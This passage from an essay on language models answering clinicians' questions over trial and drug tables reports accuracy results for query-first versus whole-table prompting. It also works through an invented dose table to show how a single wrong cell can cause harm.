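Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, compared querying a medical table with reading it, as Wang and Liu had planned to do for their football database. The table has 32 columns and 159 records of cancer drug trials. They wrote 1,500 questions that require a value the table doesn't store, such as a drug's target class, which the model has to work out from the drug's name.

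The system first has the model, Qwen3.8 27B, write a database query that selects the relevant trials. A short program or the model then works out the missing value for each trial. In the simplest alternative, the same model receives the whole table in its prompt.

| | Query first | Whole table in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant trials found | 99.3% | 90.5% |
| Questions with exactly the right trials | 84.3% | 46.1% |
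| Questions with every row correct | 67.0% | 35.5% |
| Tokens per question | 8,600 | 28,500 |

The two methods differ in more than the query, but another test changed only that step. When the model picked the trials by reading the table instead of using a query, the share of fully correct answers on a subset of the questions fell from 66.8% to 37.8%. The researchers consider missing trials a more serious error than wrong labels, because a reader can check a label against the value next to it but can't tell from the answer that a trial is missing.

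Even with queries, about one in ten of the trials the system returned did not belong in the answer. On another 1,500 questions, which asked only for stored values, its answers exactly matched the reference answers 58.9% of the time, though some of those reference answers may be faulty.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the information requested. The next table gives F1 for some of the fields. The last column gives the scores after the system had learned from the correct answers to 299 other questions.

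| Information requested | Whole table | Query first | Query first, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing schedule | 0% | 21% | 93% |
| Chemotherapy drugs in the regimen | 11% | 14% | 66% |
| Type of main outcome | 54% | 62% | 92% |
| Trial size (in bands) | 77% | 90% | 90% |
| Number of treatment groups | 78% | 91% | 91% |
| Drug's target class | 81% | 88% | 90% |

Dosing schedules, which come from free-text descriptions of treatment, were among the hardest fields. The numbers in them were probably not the reason, since trial size and the number of groups were much easier. Their score rose from 21% to 93%, which suggests that the system could find the information but had been giving it in the wrong form. Corrections can also make results worse: for one class of drugs, the system applied a rule it had learned for a neighbouring class, and F1 fell from 100% to 6%.

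No clinician used the system in the study. The researchers generated the questions from templates that clinicians had written, and took the corrections from the answer key. They had access to the benchmark questions while developing the system, so it may perform worse on new questions or other tables.

### What these tests measure

The effect of popularity on accuracy is well established for medical codes, but the studies measure how often hospitals or researchers use a code, not how many patients have the disease. The two can differ, because a rare disease can be famous and a common complaint can have an obscure code. The results therefore suggest, but don't show, that models know less about the symptoms or treatment of rarer diseases.

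The effect of numbers is less clear. Models did worse on longer ICD codes, which, like exact numbers, are wrong if even one character is wrong. In the trial table, however, free text caused more errors than simple numeric fields.

None of these studies tested the effect of table size. Soroush and colleagues asked for one code at a time, Born and colleagues always used batches of up to 50 phrases, and the trial table always had 159 records. The expectation that larger clinical tables contain more errors comes from tests on general and financial data.

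The coding studies also don't test whether models can recall drug doses or the normal ranges for laboratory results. The usual dose of a common drug should be easier to recall than a code, because many texts repeat it and it is often a round number. The dose for a rarely used drug, or for a patient with kidney disease, probably appears in far fewer texts. Normal ranges differ between laboratories, so a model could give a range that is correct for one laboratory but wrong for the one that ran the patient's test.

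### One wrong digit in a drug table

Suppose a doctor asks for the doses of four drugs, including the renal adjustment, which is the change for patients whose kidneys work poorly. These are the correct values (the drugs are invented):

| Drug | Dose | Unit | Times a day | Renal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | mg | 2 | Halve the dose |
| B | 15 | mg | 1 | None |
| C | 125 | micrograms | 1 | Halve the dose |
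| D | 40 | mg | 1 | Do not use |

Each of the following errors affects only one of the 20 cells:

| Error | Result if someone relies on the table |
|---|---|
| A's dose is 510 | 2% too much |
| B's dose is 75 | Five times the correct dose |
| B's dose is empty | Someone has to look it up |
| C's unit is mg | 1,000 times the correct dose |
| A's renal adjustment is "None" | Patients with kidney disease get twice the correct dose |
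| D's renal adjustment is empty | The reader may assume that no change is needed |

With exact matching and empty cells counted as wrong, all six tables would have a cell-level F1 of 95%. A numeric tolerance of ±10% would accept the harmless error in A's dose, but the overdose and the empty cell would still count equally as errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose a confidence threshold that would distinguish a wrong dose from an empty cell. If a wrong dose is 20 times as harmful as an empty cell, the model should fill in the cell only if its chance of being right is above 95%. If it is 100 times as harmful, the threshold rises to 99%.

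An empty cell is safe only if the reader understands it as unknown. In the renal column, a reader could also take it to mean that no adjustment is needed, which would be dangerous for drug D. The schema should therefore have separate values for "none" and "not known" and not allow blanks.

These consequences are hypothetical, because the studies described here compare models' answers with reference answers and don't measure harm to patients. A pharmacist or a hospital's prescribing software might catch the fivefold dose before anyone takes it, and a wrong billing code may lead only to a rejected claim. To find out how often such errors reach patients, researchers would have to track how the tables are used and record which errors people corrected and which they acted on.
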